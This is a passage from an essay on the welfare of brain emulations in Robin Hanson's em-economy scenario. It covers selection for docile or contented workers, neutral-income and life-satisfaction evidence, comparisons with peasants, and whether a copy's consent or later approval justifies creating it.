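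Caplan is right about the analogies, because we can learn little about someone who is one in ten million from a survey of ordinary workers. But docility and productivity are different traits, and many jobs need people who argue. A contract lawyer who never objects will let her clients sign bad contracts. An economy that runs entirely on emulations also needs managers, inventors and salespeople, so competition would probably multiply several kinds of personality, with Caplan's humble servants doing the jobs where obedience is most useful.

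Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whether fear motivates skilled workers. Hanson argues that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain to motivate people, which suggests that it doesn't work well for such jobs. Caplan replies that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and he thinks fear of execution motivated them very effectively. The legal freedom to quit could affect how selected minds feel, even though it hardly affects their wages. Emulations who enjoy their work have an advantage if they can leave a cruel employer, but if they can't, selection may favour minds that work well when frightened.

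### Loving life and being unhappy

In an online exchange with Hanson, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong suggested that competition would weed out minds that don't want to live or that refuse to work for subsistence pay. The survivors would love life and accept low wages, but they wouldn't necessarily be happy. Armstrong also worried about minds that desperately want to continue and can't. A little bad luck could end an emulation that expects to earn only what it needs to keep running.

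Hanson answered that almost any competitive future contains a lot of death, broadly understood, and that whether individuals feel terror about it depends on psychology and framing. The gamble with a thousand copies supports his point about terror, since clans whose members dread ending would turn down profitable risks. But it doesn't resolve Armstrong's worry about unhappiness, because an emulation could badly want its next contract and barely enjoy it, as many smokers do with cigarettes.

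Robson and Robalino's account of why creatures have preferences makes this gap easier to understand. An animal has too few offspring to learn by trial and error what is good for reproduction. In one of their examples, an individual tries two options once each and then commits to whichever produced more offspring, choosing at random if they tie. It picks the worse option a third of the time. A built-in taste for the better option avoids the mistake because it reflects the experience of many ancestors. They think this taste exists as brain activity that drives choice, but suggest only tentatively that the activity is also felt as pleasure.

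A lender with records of a million careers has much less need for built-in tastes, because it can see which copies earn most and finance more of them, whatever they feel. Even if selection made work more rewarding, the effect on mood might not last. Robson and Robalino argue that utility has to adapt to circumstances because signals in the brain are noisy. This would explain the "hedonic treadmill", where people get used to improvements and end up about as happy as before. Emulations might also get used to low wages, which is some reassurance.

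### Are happier people more productive?

Hanson's optimism depends on happiness helping people work. *Superintelligence 18* lists this among the considerations in Bostrom's book, along with the absence of injury and selection for people who like work. It leaves open whether emulations would be happy working all the time. Studies of present-day workers suggest that good moods help people work, at least a little.

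The best field evidence comes from *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2024), by Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward, who surveyed sales staff at British Telecom's eleven call centres every week for six months. Because good sales might also make workers happy, they used changes in mood caused by local weather to isolate the effect of happiness on sales. When workers were happier, they made more calls per hour and turned more of them into sales, but did not work longer hours. The University of Oxford, announcing an early version of the study, put the gain at 13%.

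In *Happiness and Productivity*, Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi (2015) made randomly chosen people happier, for example with a comedy clip, and then paid everyone for each correct answer on a simple arithmetic task. The happier group was about 12% more productive. A further experiment found that people who had recently suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family did worse, although those events were not randomly assigned.

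Both studies concern changes in a person's mood. Selection would mostly choose between people, and the gloomy lawyer might do better work on a bad day than the cheerful one does on a good day. The closest evidence on differences between people is a 2001 review by the psychologist Timothy Judge and colleagues, *The Job Satisfaction–Job Performance Relationship*. They combined 312 samples, totaling about 54,000 workers, and estimated a correlation of 0.30 between job satisfaction and performance, which means satisfaction accounts for only about 9% of the variation in performance.

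Even a modest correlation between performance and satisfaction could matter a lot under strong selection. If firms drew a thousand clans from ten billion people, they would be copying roughly the best performer in every ten million. If both traits follow bell curves, the average winner would then be about 1.6 standard deviations more satisfied than the average worker. About one winner in twenty would still be less satisfied than average, which would mean about fifty billion minds in a world of a trillion emulations split equally among a thousand clans.

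That calculation is close to the best case for Hanson, because it assumes that the correlation holds among people far more productive than almost anyone in the data, which may not be true. Extreme performers may owe their success to obsession or anxiety, even if contentment helps most people. Some of the correlation also exists because good performance makes workers today more satisfied, by earning them raises, promotions and praise. Emulations on near-subsistence wages would get no large raises, and one whose colleagues are all copies of her would have little chance to stand out.

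Firms would also select for willingness to accept low pay. The people who accept the least might love their work, or they might think they deserve nothing better. If the second group is larger, selecting for low pay could undo any happiness gained by selecting for performance. The studies of mood and sales can't settle this because they don't measure how little pay people would accept in order to exist.

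### Could competition remove play, or consciousness?

Bostrom fears more than unhappy workers. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, he suggests that humour, music, dance and art may have evolved partly as displays that were hard to fake, and that they may not stay useful. A future economy might reward constant, repetitive work and leave no room for anything people do for fun. In another scenario, uploaded minds gradually replace their own mental faculties with modules bought from specialists, until no conscious person is left in the system. As *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's later book, the Earth might then have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

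A population of emulations could lose play through copying alone. Some people hardly play, and if they work for less, competition will multiply copies of them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argues that emulations who care about beautiful surroundings would lose to ones who ignore them and think only about the job. Hanson answers that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That is convincing for a pleasant office, but less so for an afternoon of football, which takes hours that a competitor could spend working. Games and jokes would survive only if, like rest, they kept emulations productive enough to make up for the time they take.

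If all humans are conscious and faithful emulations of them are too, choosing which ones to copy cannot produce an unconscious emulation. Somebody would have to change the minds or replace them. When a reader at Econlib proposed keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed while leaving the rest working. Bostrom's worry about the loss of consciousness therefore applies mainly to a later period, when engineers understand minds well enough to rebuild them, or to a world where artificial minds undercut emulations.

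Alexander thinks the trouble could start much sooner, with the limited tweaks that Hanson already allows. Hanson suggests that emulations might suppress their sexuality to save time and attention, and Alexander says a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do that. Simulated stimulants could act on chosen parts of the brain, with no body to damage, and a saved copy could replace any mind that went wrong. He expects employers to use these stimulants constantly, until workers are neurologically incapable of letting their thoughts wander. If a boss controlled an emulation's reward centres, Alexander thinks the emulation's condition would be worse than slavery, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such a worker to be conscious.

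His examples show that small changes could give emulations characters well outside the existing human range, which choosing whom to copy could not do. But he assumes these changes would leave the workers just as good at their jobs. Stimulants might suit an emulation who checks invoices for an hour and then ends. An inventor or a negotiator may get her best ideas while her mind is wandering, so a firm that gave her stimulants to keep her focused could lose to one that didn't.

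## Whether life at subsistence would be worth living

An emulation that likes its job could still have a bad life if it can afford almost nothing beyond its hardware. Whether its life would be bad depends on two levels of income that people often treat as the same.

### The running cost and the neutral income

An emulation has both a running cost and a neutral income, the income at which its life is neither good nor bad for it. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) defines the same idea for humans as the income below which living is worse for someone than being dead.

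A simple formula for the welfare of an hour at income $y$, for a mind whose neutral income is $y_0$, is

$$u(y) = \ln\frac{y}{y_0}$$

Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of welfare, and welfare is zero at the neutral income $y_0$. In the model economy, the running cost is 0.5. At a wage of 0.5, an emulation with a neutral income of 0.3 gets about 0.5 units of welfare from each hour, so its life is worth living even though it has nothing left over after paying its running cost. An emulation with a neutral income of 0.8 can also pay its running cost indefinitely, but it gets about −0.5 units from each hour, so its life is bad.

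The income a human needs to survive can be higher or lower than the income at which their life is worth living. A cheerful hermit may enjoy life on a diet that is slowly killing him, while someone in constant severe pain may have a bad life on any income. For most poor people, though, the two levels are linked, because the food that keeps them alive also stops them from being hungry. But an emulation's spending on hardware only keeps its brain running, and how its life feels depends on its temperament, work and company.

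If every emulation had a neutral income of 0.8 and refused to make copies with bad lives, copying in the model would stop at about 3,900 emulations, when wages reached what Hanson calls a values limit. But if enough of them made copies anyway, out of optimism or loyalty to the clan, the population would eventually reach 10,000, and all of them would have lives not worth living.

### What an emulation's poverty would consist of

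Hanson's scenario lacks much of what makes poverty terrible for humans, such as hunger, illness and pain, and millions of emulations can share the same virtual palace. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom think digital lives could be free of pain and disease and full of happiness.

A poor emulation lacks time. An hour of leisure in a virtual palace costs as much in hardware as an hour at work, but earns nothing. Suppose an emulation's pay for a twelve-hour day is 10% more than it costs to run for the whole day, including rest and sleep. At the same hourly pay, it can cut its working day to 10.9 hours without falling into debt. With a margin of 1%, it can cut only about seven minutes. With a margin of 50%, it needs to work only eight hours, like many office workers today. "Near subsistence" could mean either 1% or 50%, so it could describe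 an emulation with almost no choice about how to spend its day or one with an ordinary working life.

Poor emulations also have little protection against bad luck. A human between jobs can eat cheaply for a month, but an emulation running at full speed uses up its savings at the usual rate. It could slow down or pause until someone wants to hire it, which needn't be painful, but it might never wake, or might wake to find its friends centuries older.

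Most emulations would be task copies. If a task copy's ending is only a kind of forgetting, it isn't much of a hardship. If it is death, almost everyone in this world dies young, although without the illness and grief that usually come with dying young. Either way, task copies spend nearly all their hours working, so they get very little of the leisure that makes Hanson's scenario sound pleasant.

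### Hanson's verdict and the sushi master

Hanson discusses whether the em world would be good in *Choices*, a chapter near the end of his book. He starts with how most people judge distant futures. In a study, people who imagined possible societies in 2050 cared most about how honest, warm and caring the inhabitants would be, and very little about pleasure, wealth, poverty or disease. Hanson suspects that people talk this way about the far future partly to show that they respect moral norms. If he is right, popular reactions to the em world are poor evidence about how well emulations would live.

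His own view of the em world is favourable. But when an Econlib blogger asked him to rate some futures from 0 to 10, he gave 5 to reaching the em era and 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they die out. He explained that civilisation would have a decent chance of lasting beyond the em era. The ratings are mainly about survival, not the quality of an emulation's daily life. He also stressed that he writes as an expert on facts, not values.

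Hanson discusses the quality of daily life in a blog post, *Jiro Lives Worth Living*. Jiro Ono, the subject of a documentary, is often called the best sushi chef in the world. At 85, he had been making sushi for more than seventy years and preferred to work all day, every day. Hanson had seen nobody describe the film as the tragedy of a wasted life, so he changes Jiro's circumstances one at a time and asks whether the life is still worth living.

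In the first variation, Jiro isn't rich. He gives his sushi away and has food, warmth and health but few luxuries, and he would hardly notice the lack because he is always at work. Next, Hanson imagines someone equally skilled and absorbed who makes plywood. Hanson then raises everyone else's skill until the plywood maker is only average, though his hours of concentration feel the same. Finally, Hanson imagines a world filled with trillions of copies of the few hundred most dedicated workaholics, mostly working for near-subsistence wages, and asks whether their lives are worth living.

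The argument works well against the idea that long hours and low pay are enough to make a life bad. If the plywood maker is absorbed and content, it's hard to see why he would be better off never having existed. But Hanson has to assume that he stays absorbed after each change, and in the third variation he might not. Part of the pleasure of a craft may come from knowing that you are unusually good at it, and a worker surrounded by copies of himself would be only as good as everyone around him.

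The last step also leaves out the short-lived copies who would do most of the work. Jiro is always looking for small improvements, and he has had seventy years to make them. If a copy made for a single task discovered a better way to cut tuna, the discovery would be lost when the copy ended, unless it had written it down. The copy would have Jiro's skill and his love of the work, but it couldn't expect to keep getting better at it. The documentary is therefore a better guide to the lives of permanent workers than to those of the short-lived copies, who would outnumber them.

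### Does wanting to live show that life is good?

Hanson predicts that most ems will think being an em is good, but Armstrong pointed out that minds can love life without being happy. Defenders reply that wanting to live must be some evidence of a good life, even if it isn't proof.

Wanting to continue living is weaker evidence of a good life if many people with bad lives want to continue too. Suppose that, without selection, 95% of people with good lives and 50% of people with bad ones would say they want to go on. If we initially think a particular life has a 50% chance of being good, hearing "I want to go on" should raise our estimate to about 66%. Now suppose that employers have mostly copied minds that want to go on whether or not their lives are good, so that the figures are 99% and 95%. The same statement should then raise our estimate only to 51%. A trillion such statements wouldn't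 help much, because they would all come from minds selected for their willingness to make them.

A better question would be whether an emulation would rather experience a particular afternoon or be switched off until six o'clock, if its work would get done and its pay would be the same either way. An emulation that would skip most of its afternoons, but is desperate to stay alive, probably doesn't enjoy its life much. A researcher could offer an emulation this choice, which humans can only imagine. Selection would still affect the answers, but less directly, because being willing to skip a dull hour needn't make an emulation a worse worker.

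### What the theories of welfare say

For a hedonist, the neutral level is where pleasant and unpleasant experience cancel out. Suppose a permanent worker sleeps for eight hours, works for twelve and enjoys each of its four free hours at a welfare of 1. Its day is worth living as long as its average working hour is better than −1/3, so it can dislike its work a little and still have a good life. A task copy that only works has no free time to offset unpleasant work, so its life is good only if the work is pleasant. If the original would find the job mildly boring, a hedonist should prefer one permanent worker with evenings off to a series of cheaper task copies.

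A desire theorist counts satisfied desires in a life's favor and frustrated ones against it, giving more weight to stronger desires. A life is at the neutral level when the two balance. On this view, a workaholic whose main wish is to do good work is doing well, even if the work isn't much fun. Emulations that want children or badly want to see tomorrow fare worse. Many desire theorists count only the desires someone would have if they were well informed, which makes the verdict less certain. An emulation that has worked every day for subjective centuries may not know whether it would want a different life.

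On objective-list theories, goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship make a life better, and things like pain and humiliation make it worse, whatever the person wants or enjoys. There is no agreed way to weigh these items, so the neutral level is hard to place. A permanent emulation might have deep expertise and more trustworthy friends than almost anyone alive today, but it would probably have no children and little variety. A task copy has its original's knowledge and memories of friendship but hardly any time to use them, so its life rates worst if we treat it as a separate person.

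All three theories rate the life of a permanent worker who loves its job fairly favorably. They differ much more on a worker who is driven and joyless, because a hedonist may rate its life below zero while a desire theorist rates it well above zero.

### Where is zero on a ten-point scale?

Most evidence about how well people live comes from asking them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. To use it here, we need to know the rating above which a life is worth living. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by how much they improve wellbeing, has collected eight estimates of this number, ranging from 0.56 to 6.05.

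The wording of the question explains a lot of the spread. In the institute's own pilot survey, people on average placed the point at which they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3, but the point at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. The lowest figure, 0.56, came from seventy people in Ghana and Kenya whom interviewers asked at what point life becomes worse than dying. The largest survey, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the United Kingdom, produced two figures of about 2.4 and 2.5. The average of all eight is 2.8.

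The value assigned to a life depends heavily on which point on the scale is treated as neutral. The institute gives the example of someone who lives thirty more years at 7 out of 10. Those years are worth 60 points if neutral is 5, and 150 if neutral is 2. An emulation that rates its life at 4 would have a bad existence if neutral is 5 and a good one if neutral is 2.

The institute argues that the right zero point depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the zero point should probably be 5 on the happiness scale, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If welfare is a person's overall judgement of their life, each person may be entitled to choose their own zero point. The institute suggests that these two answers might be compatible, if people think a life they would rate 2 for satisfaction would be about neutral for happiness.

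People may also set their zero without knowing how much better their lives could be. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys*, an online discussion of the pilot, a reader with a chronic illness wrote that most of their worst days after therapy were better than most of their best days before it, and that their younger self had no idea how satisfied they could be. A clan of emulations would have an advantage here, because it could compare reports from thousands of members with the same past but different working conditions.

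People who rate their lives very low don't always give up on life. According to Our World in Data (2025), two-thirds of Afghans in a recent study rated their lives at 0 or 1, and researchers found no lower national average in records going back to 1946. The country had been through a 20-year war in which more than 165,000 Afghans died violently (University of Toronto, *After 20-year war, Afghanistan reports lowest well-being in recorded history*). Most of the survey-based neutral points would make the lives of those two-thirds worse than neutral, yet nearly all of them go on living. This is a reason to doubt either the neutral points or the idea that people who carry on must have good lives.

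### Happiness on very little money

Average life satisfaction tends to be lower in poorer countries. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) point out in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* that no country with an output below $4,500 per person had an average rating above 5.5 out of 10 in the 2022 *World Happiness Report*. Only countries above $40,000 per person averaged more than 7.

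Their own results are very different. They interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents, in rural communities that live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person per year, and more than a third of households had received no cash during the study. Average life satisfaction was 6.8. Four sites averaged more than 8, as high as in the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

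Some of the gap between these sites and poor countries exists because the surveys asked different questions. The researchers asked people how satisfied they were, whereas the international poll asks them to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life, which may make them think more about money. In the most recent comparison, answers to the satisfaction question were about one point higher in the same countries. Subtracting one point from the sites' average still leaves 5.8, which is higher than the average in any country with an output below $4,500.

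Ratings of a whole life might miss how people feel from hour to hour, so Miñarro, Reyes-García and colleagues (2021), in *Happy without money*, also measured mood. They interviewed 678 people in fishing communities in the Solomon Islands and Bangladesh about their lives and their emotions the previous day, and phoned 77 fishers twice a day at random times to ask how they felt. On all three measures, people in the communities that used money least were about as happy as people in rich countries.

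The phone results are weaker than they sound. The Solomon Islanders, who relied least on money, supplied only 163 of the 1,165 calls, and their phones kept running out of battery. The researchers also left out calls in which someone mentioned only a physical state, such as being tired or hungry. That is reasonable in a study of emotion, but it could hide part of what is bad about poverty. The omission matters less for emulations because they would never be hungry, though they may get tired.

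Other surveys are less positive. *Happy just because*, a study of 474 adults in three Indigenous societies in Bolivia, Cameroon and Indonesia, found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral. People mostly explained their answers when they were dissatisfied, as if moderate happiness needed no explanation, and the most common reason they gave was health. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) warns that people living in poverty don't share the romantic view of it that outsiders sometimes have.

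Decerf and colleagues asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries how bad they thought poverty would be. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in, say, ten years. A drug could give them ten more years, but paying for it would leave them in poverty for the rest of their lives. Someone who turns it down prefers ten ordinary years to twenty poor ones, which implies that they value a poor year at most half as much as an ordinary one. By varying the numbers, the researchers estimated that the median respondent considered a year in poverty worth 95% less than an ordinary year, while the average reduction was 71%.

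Taken literally, the median implies that a poor life is barely worth living. The researchers assumed that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead, so the result could not have come out any worse. Most respondents also imagined falling from a higher income to their own country's poverty line, which was $16,800 a year in the United States and $950 in Nigeria. The median loss in Nigeria was much smaller, at 64%. A newly poor American loses a home and perhaps friends, as well as the things that money buys, while a fisher who has always lived on very little may have suffered no such loss.

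The surveys of small communities are more relevant to emulations in one way, because they show that people can be happy on almost no income. But the people in them mostly feed themselves, often live near nature and relatives, and can still go fishing in a week when they earn no money. An emulation has to earn enough every hour to rent the hardware it runs on, so it depends on the market more than any human does. In Galbraith and colleagues' data, household assets explained about 5% of the variation in life satisfaction, and taking account of which village people lived in raised this to 35%. If clans are as trusting as Hanson expects, belonging to one might be like living in a good village, though everyone in it would work twelve hours a day.

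### Eighty-four hours a week

Working twelve hours every day makes an 84-hour week, and people tend to be less happy while they work. In *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2017), Alex Bryson and George MacKerron used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of people in Britain at random moments what they were doing and how happy they were. Across more than a million responses, people were less happy during paid work than during any of the other 39 activities listed, except being ill in bed.

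That result suggests that replacing most of an ordinary person's leisure with work would make their average hour noticeably worse. It doesn't show that work is worse than no experience at all, because the least pleasant part of a good day can still be pleasant, and the app only ranks activities against each other.

Working very long weeks may add other harms. Gillian Weston and colleagues (2019) compared the working hours and depressive symptoms of about 23,000 adults in the United Kingdom. Women who worked 55 hours or more a week had more symptoms than women who worked 35 to 40, but there was no clear difference among men. The study can't show that the hours caused the symptoms, since people who work that much may also have worse jobs. Some of the best-known risks of long hours, such as strokes and heart disease, wouldn't affect an emulation.

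The main reason to hope that emulations would do better than these people is that emulations could be picked from billions for loving their work, and none of these people were. But for every person like Jiro, thousands work the same hours because they need the money, and employers would pick people like Jiro only if it were profitable.

### The comparison with peasants

In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson repeated that most humans and animals in history have lived near subsistence. On this argument, if we think our ancestors' lives were worth living, we should expect the same of emulations' lives.

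Historians disagree about how well our ancestors lived. In *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) says life for the great majority was "truly nasty, brutish, and short" from 5000 BC to AD 1500. Better technology led to more people instead of better lives, and people who took up farming became shorter, sicker and more unequal. Replying to a critic, DeLong (2023) accepted that the pre-modern world was not uniformly miserable, but he thinks its ups and downs are what a Malthusian economy looks like in practice.

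The historian Bret Devereaux, in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), doubts that societies reached the Malthusian limit very often. Farming populations grew slowly, and a plague, an invasion or a better way of farming usually arrived before they ran out of room, so a good period could last for centuries. He adds that two societies can be equally short of land and still have very different living standards. A peasant who eats 3,000 calories a day under a tiled roof, with good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, is better off than one who eats the same in a mud hut and has to pump water at a well.

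Emulations would not have the protection of slow population growth. A farming population that grows by 0.1% a year takes about 2,300 years to become ten times as large, while emulations that double every month take less than four months. Population growth would use up the gains from a new invention almost at once, so emulations could be driven to subsistence, as peasants rarely were, and stay there. But Devereaux's point about roofs and aqueducts applies even more strongly to emulations, because once somebody has designed a beautiful virtual city, another million residents can enjoy it at very little extra cost.

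Emulations would also escape the worst part of a peasant's life. In *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part II* (2025), Devereaux describes a pattern of death that lasted through the 1700s, in which roughly half of all children died before they grew up. In Malthus's theory, this suffering stops the population from growing. An emulation population stops growing when making another copy is no longer profitable, which doesn't require anyone to starve or lose a child.

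So peasant life is poor evidence that emulations' lives would be either good or bad. Much of what DeLong finds terrible about peasants' lives was hunger and disease, which emulations wouldn't have. But no one surveyed medieval peasants about how satisfied they were, and even if their lives were good, that may have been partly because of children, festivals and slack seasons in the farming year, which emulations might not have.

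### Are ordinary lives barely worth living?

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks people overestimate how good their own lives are. In *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), he argues that most people, even in rich countries, live lives not far above the neutral level and often fall below it, because their good and bad moments nearly cancel out. Tännsjö is a hedonist, and he thinks much of what rich people have makes little lasting difference to how they feel.

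If he is right, an emulation whose life is barely worth living could still be about as happy as a comfortable office worker in Stockholm. The em world would then be a much smaller step down for its inhabitants than it sounds.

One reply to Tännsjö is that people in the richest countries rate their lives at around 7 on average, far above most estimates of the neutral point. He could answer that people are judging their lives as a whole, with their jobs and families in mind, and that their experience from hour to hour may be much less pleasant than their ratings imply. But the mood studies don't support him very well either, since even poor fishers reported mostly positive emotions when researchers phoned them at random.

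Another reply is that Tännsjö's claim makes ordinary lives implausibly fragile. If a typical life is only just above zero, a mild toothache for an hour or two each day could make it not worth living. Very few people with a mild chronic illness would accept that about their own lives. Tännsjö can say that they are deceiving themselves, but he needs a reason to trust his own estimate over theirs. His claim is also much harder to defend if welfare includes getting what we want, or having knowledge and friends, because many people have plenty of these on days when they feel nothing special.

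Even if Tännsjö is right, that is only partly reassuring about emulations, because when average welfare is close to zero, many lives are below zero. Suppose that welfare is normally distributed across a thousand clans of equal size, with a mean of 0.2 per hour and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 345 of the clans would then have lives that are bad overall, which is 345 billion people in a population of a trillion. Some of them might be excellent workers, and their employers would have no financial reason to stop copying them.

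## What consent and later approval justify

Hanson expects most emulations to be more grateful than we are for being alive, because they would remember agreeing to the plans that produced them. Perhaps emulations who agreed beforehand and are glad afterwards have no complaint, even if they are poor and work all day.

Suppose Ruth, an emulation who reviews contracts, agrees on Monday to a hundred copies of herself in return for a small fee. A lender pays for the copies, and each copy must repay the loan that funded it. In the units of the model economy, a copy earns 0.7 a day and pays the lender 0.1. The remaining 0.6 covers its running costs of 0.5 and exceeds Ruth's neutral income of 0.55, so the copy's life is slightly better than neutral.

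The argument from consent would then go like this:

1. Ruth agreed freely and knew the terms.
2. Each copy remembers agreeing, so the agreement is the copy's own.
3. The copies approve of having come into existence, and so does the clan as a whole.
4. Treating someone in a way that she agreed to, and still approves of, does not wrong her.
5. So making the copies wrongs none of them.

### Did Ruth really agree?

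Many emulations might never get Ruth's choice. Caplan predicts at Econlib (2016) that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard emulations as human. He also thinks humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of someone could secretly make millions more and torture them until they worked. The argument from consent does not justify either practice.

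A copy that clearly remembers saying yes might still have been tricked. Suppose Ruth thinks the loan is a bad idea, but, because her mood and the lender's wording vary, there is a 2% chance that she agrees each time he asks. If the lender has an archived version of her, he can start a copy from it, ask, delete the copy if it refuses, and try again. Over a hundred attempts, there is an 87% chance that she agrees at least once. Every copy then made from the one that agreed would remember agreeing but not the earlier refusals. Establishing the first premise therefore requires a record of every request, which the copies' memories can't supply.

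### Does the agreement bind the copies?

By Monday night, 101 people remember agreeing to the loans. One of them still has Ruth's savings, her marriage and her old job, and the other hundred have debts. If Ruth expected to be the one who kept everything, she was signing on behalf of other people. Their memory of signing doesn't make the debt theirs, just as a vivid memory of signing a neighbour's mortgage application wouldn't make someone liable for the mortgage.

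Ruth might instead have reasoned that she had a 100 in 101 chance of waking up in debt, and agreed anyway. Her copies would then have much less to complain about, because she accepted for herself the position they are now in. *Procreative Justice* has a similar rule for parents, which permits having a child only if it would not be irrational for the parent to accept the same risk herself in exchange for being allowed to have the child. It also requires the parent to be motivated in large part by a desire to love and raise the child. If Ruth agreed only for the fee, she could satisfy the rule about risk but would break the rule about motives, as the lender almost certainly does.

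Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, have argued over whether copying is more objectionable than having children. One view in the comments is that a copier's consent is stronger than a parent's, and that copying an adult is less intrusive than making a child live as a dependant for years. A reader replied that they objected only to creating emulations carelessly, while knowing that their lives wouldn't be good. Both could be right, because Ruth knows far more about what her copies will want than any parent knows about a child, but she also has less excuse for ignoring what they want.

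Suppose each copy is Ruth, so the promise is its own. People can still make promises that others shouldn't hold them to. Courts will usually make a borrower pay, but they generally won't force anyone to do personal work she has promised, and bankruptcy can release her from her debts. A bankrupt copy would still have to pay its running costs, however.

### When wages fall after the copying

The copies' lives are worth living only while the wage stays above 0.65. In the model economy, the wage falls from 0.7 to 0.65 as the number of emulations grows from about 5,100 to about 5,900. If capital is fixed and the number of emulations doubles every month, this takes about six days. By the following Monday, the copies could all have lives below the neutral level, even though each can still pay its running costs and repayments.

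Ruth, who reviews contracts, might think of the legal doctrine of frustration, which ends an agreement when an event it didn't provide for makes it radically different from what the parties had in mind. But her copies couldn't easily rely on it, because falling wages are highly predictable in an economy where people copy workers for profit. Ruth accepted that risk if she understood it on Monday, but if she assumed that wages would stay at 0.7, she agreed to an arrangement that never came about.

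Accepting a risk also doesn't settle what others should do if the bad outcome happens. If the wage falls to 0.6, a copy keeps 0.5 after its repayment, which is 0.05 short of its neutral income. Ruth couldn't cover the shortfall for a hundred copies, because it would total 5 a day, more than eight times her own wage. The lender could cover it by halving the repayments. The copies would have a much weaker complaint under an agreement that tied repayments to wages than under one that left them with all the risk.

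### Kavka's slave child

In *The Ethics of Procreation*, Kazez (2010) retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A couple want a yacht that costs $50,000, so they sign an irrevocable contract to create a child and hand him over to an evil man as a slave. The master turns out to be reasonably enlightened. The child has a life worth living, would insist on this if asked, and doesn't wish that he had never been born.

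Most people think the couple did something terrible, but it is hard to say whom they harmed, because this child would not have existed without the contract. Kavka points out in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that very small differences in the circumstances of conception determine which people come to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets this fact against the intuition that a bad act must be bad for someone. Kavka answered that the couple misused their power to create people by treating the child's creation merely as a means to a yacht.

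The slave child case is a serious objection to relying on approval alone, because the child approves of his existence as sincerely as any copy of Ruth could. The copies also remember agreeing. If making them is less objectionable than making the slave child, the agreement has to explain why, so any doubts about Monday's agreement matter a great deal.

Emulations can also make a complaint that the slave child can't. In *Persons in Prospect*, twenty-second-century people who commute on foot because of our waste have to acknowledge that we couldn't have saved resources for them, because different people would then have been born. Ruth's copies don't have to concede this. If the lender had charged 0.05 a day instead of 0.1, the same file would have started on the same hardware on the same Monday, and presumably the same copy would have woken up with a smaller debt, so it can say that the lender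 could have done better for it. The lender could answer that he wouldn't have lent on easier terms, but this is a fact about what he was willing to do, and the slave child's parents could have said something similar.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers whether a person's gladness to be alive can cancel a complaint about how he came into existence. He discusses a man whose mother was fourteen when she had him. The man's early life was hard, but he was glad to be alive and resented the suggestion that his mother should have waited. If he had a right to a better start, Parfit argues, he could waive it, and there would then be no objection to what she did to him. Parfit still thinks it would be better if a girl in her position waited and had a different child, who would get a better start.

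A waiver covers only the person who gives it. If ninety-five of Ruth's copies are glad to exist and five are not, the ninety-five can't forgive anyone on behalf of the five. Ruth can't know in advance which copies will have bad luck, so she would be relying on forgiveness that some of them may never give.

### What approval from selected minds can show

Approval might matter because it is evidence that someone's life is good. It might also matter because people have some authority over what counts as wronging them, even when they judge their own interests badly. Selection for people who approve makes their approval weaker evidence, for the same reason that it weakens the evidence from wanting to live. But it doesn't obviously weaken their authority over what wrongs them, just as nuns' vows are no less their own because their convent admits only women who want to be nuns.

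Philosophers have a related worry about adaptive preferences, which people form to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's standard example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, a woman who has never been allowed to study may say she doesn't care for books. We have reason to discount what she says, because she might have wanted to study if she had been free to.

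Selection can produce equally convenient preferences without anyone adapting. Ruth may have preferred work to holidays since she was a student, long before she met a lender. It's as if somebody found the foxes that had never liked grapes and filled the forest with copies of them. Their indifference is sincere, and giving them grapes wouldn't help. Their approval is therefore better evidence of what they want than the original fox's was, but it is little evidence of whether their lives contain much that is good.

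The two processes could also work together. A copy of Ruth that has spent fifty subjective years repaying loans might have stopped wanting anything it can't afford. One way to check would be to show the copy's working conditions to an archived Ruth from before she first borrowed, and ask whether she would agree to them. If she refuses but the copy approves, the copy has probably adapted.

Approval by the whole clan adds less than it seems to. Because the copies share Ruth's temperament, a hundred of their opinions are closer to one opinion than to a hundred independent ones. A vote also includes only the copies who are still running. If ten copies hate their lives and end them before the vote, the remaining copies could still approve unanimously.

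Members might also approve of their own creation for the clan's sake. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* examines evolutionary pressures that favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. If Ruth's clan became such a group, a copy might sincerely say that creating it was right, but mean only that it was useful to the others. We would have to ask separately whether the copy's life was good for the copy itself.

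### How clans would come to see endings

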